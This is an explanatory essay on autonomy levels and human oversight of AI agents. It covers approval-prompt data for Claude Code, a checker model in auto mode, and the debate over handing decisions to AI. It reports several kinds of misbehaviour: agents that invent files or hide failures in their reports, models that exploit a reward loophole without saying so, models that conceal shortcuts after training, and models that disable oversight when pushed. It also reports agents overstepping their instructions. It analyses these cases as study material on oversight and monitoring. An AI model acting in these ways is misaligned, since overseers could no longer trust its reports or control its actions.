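A single level of autonomy is too coarse for an agent that both sorts security alerts and disconnects servers. Ghanem, who researches computer security at Keele University and the University of Liverpool, published a framework in July 2026 that sets a maximum level for each class of action. At L0 a person acts, and at L1 the machine advises. At L2 the machine needs approval for each action. At L3 it acts within bounds that a person set beforehand, and people can veto its actions and later check a sample. At L4 it acts alone and informs people afterwards or not at all.

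Five criteria determine the maximum. The table applies them to an agent's plan to disconnect a shop's server because the server seems to be sending customer data to a thief.

| Criterion | Question | The server |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | How much harm would a mistake do? | The shop would lose sales while offline |
| Reversibility | How fast can someone undo it? | Within a minute, if automatic reconnection works |
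| Time-criticality | Must the decision come before a person could review it? | Yes, because data is leaving every second |
| Verifiability | Can something independent check the agent's judgement? | Yes, a separate monitor records the traffic |
| Adversarial exposure | Could an attacker manipulate the evidence? | Yes, with fake traffic meant to take the shop offline |

Ghanem allows L3 here if the shop has tested automatic reconnection, and otherwise L2. Reversibility is the most important criterion, because a mistake that someone can quickly undo does little harm. Verifiability also matters, because without the separate monitor an attacker could manipulate the only evidence, and another of Ghanem's rules would then limit the agent to giving advice.

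A weakness of the L2 assignment is that a request for approval may arrive too late to help if reconnection is untested and data is leaving every second. Ghanem accepts that some actions too risky to automate and too urgent for approval should be unavailable to the machine. The shop would then lose the data, so it has a strong reason to test reconnection before an attack.

The same agent may sort alerts at L4, but it needs approval to change the code that controls logins. Only people may change the bounds. Ghanem opposes requiring approval for every action, and predicts that when there are many actions, checking a sample afterwards will catch more mistakes than approving each one.

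### How people use approval prompts

By default, Claude Code originally asked before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a careful user would also accept nearly all of them.

Anthropic tested whether people were reading the prompts by giving 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. It also ran the same commands through an automated check. The last row of the table follows from Anthropic's figure of six commands that people stopped but the check allowed.

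| Who reviewed the command | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| Person | 143 (13.6%) |
| Automated check | 937 (89.0%) |
| Either of them | 943 (89.6%) |

Adding a person to the check made almost no difference. People stopped six of the 116 commands the check missed, whereas they would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's.

People also got worse during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the invented drone example, asking the operator was no longer worthwhile once the operator caught fewer than about 30% of errors.

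The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than most developers. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that interrupt less. But real users' behavior fits the result. By June 2026, 62% had at some point turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

People pay more attention to larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, though some of those rejections are probably a matter of taste. A developer might therefore get more from discussing the plan once than from answering 50 prompts to approve commands.

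In Anthropic's February data, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to be moving from consent, where a person approves actions first, to exception, where a person steps in only to stop them. Researchers compared these two arrangements in cockpits and drone control. Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but the figures don't show whether users step in before any damage is done. On the hardest tasks, the agent stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it.

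In August 2026 Anthropic began to replace most of the approval prompts with an automatic mode. The agent can read files and edit them inside the project without a check. A second Claude model reviews riskier actions and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. The agent then looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to approve actions again.

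The second model also makes mistakes. In an earlier test, it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves, but this helps only if they read more carefully than the testers did.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also accepts that people cannot approve every step of a long task. It recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, and matching checks to the risk and reversibility of each action. The second recommendation is essential, because an agent's success in fixing 1,000 web pages is little evidence of how it would handle a customer database.

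### When the agent writes its own report

Unlike a drone's battery gauge, which measures the battery, an agent's final message is text that the model generates, and it can read just as smoothly when the work is unfinished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes research in which agents hid failures by inventing files or quietly replacing a source they could not open.

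OpenAI measured a similar problem in *Introducing GPT-5*, published in August 2025. When it removed the images from a set of questions about charts, its older model, o3, still confidently described the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI counted 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive and 2.1% of GPT-5's, or about one in 48.

Models can also leave out how they reached a result. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained models on tasks with a deliberate loophole that earned full marks for wrong answers. The models learned to use it more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned it in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time.

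Training can make such omissions more common. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Judging the model by its reasoning alone would have greatly overstated its improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

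Mitchell and colleagues warn that tired users could have a similar effect. If a developer counts each approval as a success and trains the next model on it, that model may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. They propose giving agents impossible jobs, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether the agents admit failure. They also recommend comparing an agent's account of its work with a raw log of its actions.

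For the tax error, the comparison might look like this:

| The agent's report | Where the developer can check it |
|---|---|
| "All tests pass" | The test program's own results, including any tests the agent deleted |
| "I changed only the tax function" | The list of changed files |
| "I did not use customer data" | The database's access log |
| "The work cost $14" | The bill |

The agent must not be able to edit these records. They show what it did but not why, so the developer still needs its explanation. She can trust that explanation more if the rest of the report matches the records.

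A second AI can read an agent's logs faster than a person can, but it may miss the same errors the agent does. Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the share of the agent's own errors that the checker misses by the share it misses of errors planted by someone else. Suppose 5% of an agent's changes contain errors and the checker misses 10% of planted errors. If the agent and the checker fail independently, 0.5% of all changes will contain errors that get past the checker. If the checker misses 20% of the agent's own errors, the ratio is 2 and that figure doubles to 1%.

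Anthropic's figures may reflect such a gap. Its checker missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data but 17% of the 52 real actions, about three times the rate. The two sets contained different kinds of action, so shared blind spots may not be the reason. Anthropic removes one source of shared error by showing the checker only the user's messages and the agent's actions. The agent's explanations are hidden, so they can't persuade the checker to approve an action. When Anthropic included the explanations and the results of earlier actions, the checker performed worse.

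Ordinary software, such as a test program, is a more independent check because it doesn't learn from the same text as the agent. But it can only compare the code with what somebody specified. If the tax rate in the developer's tests is too high, the agent's code can pass them all and still overcharge every customer.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

These problems lead some researchers to argue for an absolute limit. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined how greater autonomy in agents affects 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. They found that risks to people grow as users give up control, and saw no clear benefit in giving it up completely. For instance, an agent with access to its owner's bank account can save them time on shopping, but it can also empty the account.

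Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* and answer six counterarguments. They respond to the claim that people slow down progress that could benefit everybody by arguing that removing people would take away human autonomy and leave people without a meaningful part in the work. They also dispute the claim that safety training and company safeguards are enough, citing tests in which leading models tried to disable oversight when researchers strongly pushed them to pursue a goal.

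The two papers mean different things by "fully autonomous". Adewumi and colleagues mean a system that sets its own objectives without responsible human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues mean one that writes and runs its own code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels omits the condition about constraints and puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top. By that table, the agent that fixed the tax error counts as fully autonomous and so should not exist, even though it could not reach the live shop.

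Supporters of more autonomy can point to the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, where programs working without human help found 54 of 63 planted software flaws, as well as 18 previously unknown flaws in real software. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* accepts that full autonomy may be justified in a closed environment, or where people would make the result worse.

These results are good evidence for letting agents work alone inside firm bounds. They don't show that an agent should be able to remove those bounds. The case for a ban is strongest for that ability, because an agent that has it has no effective limit. The case is weaker where it relies on people to supervise each step. If people stop only one dangerous command in seven, an agent with human approval may be less safe than one in a good sandbox.

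### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI leaders argued in public about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to AI far more intelligent than they are. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believed humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority. They argued that once AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing would be irrational and perhaps unethical. They compared this with self-driving cars, which they said people should use once the cars prove safer than human drivers.

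Mills also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people decide less well than AI.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." At a conference the same month, he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", as Castro (2026) reports in the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

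Amodei replied on 25 November that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. Society, he wrote, should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they praised human control while building much the same products. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

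Amodei mainly argued that Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is sound, but some decisions fall between the two. In a 2024 essay, he had imagined one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. The comparison with cars doesn't settle a case like that, because nearly everyone wants fewer crashes and anyone can count them, but people disagree about what distribution is fair.

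The leaders' stated positions are otherwise close. Amodei wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and wants people to supervise AI that helps build its successors. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that AI systems could "make decisions that people no longer understand or control".

People could lose that understanding without agreeing to a handover. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". For example, a parliament might keep the right to reject a budget drafted by an AI but have only the AI's summary to judge it by.
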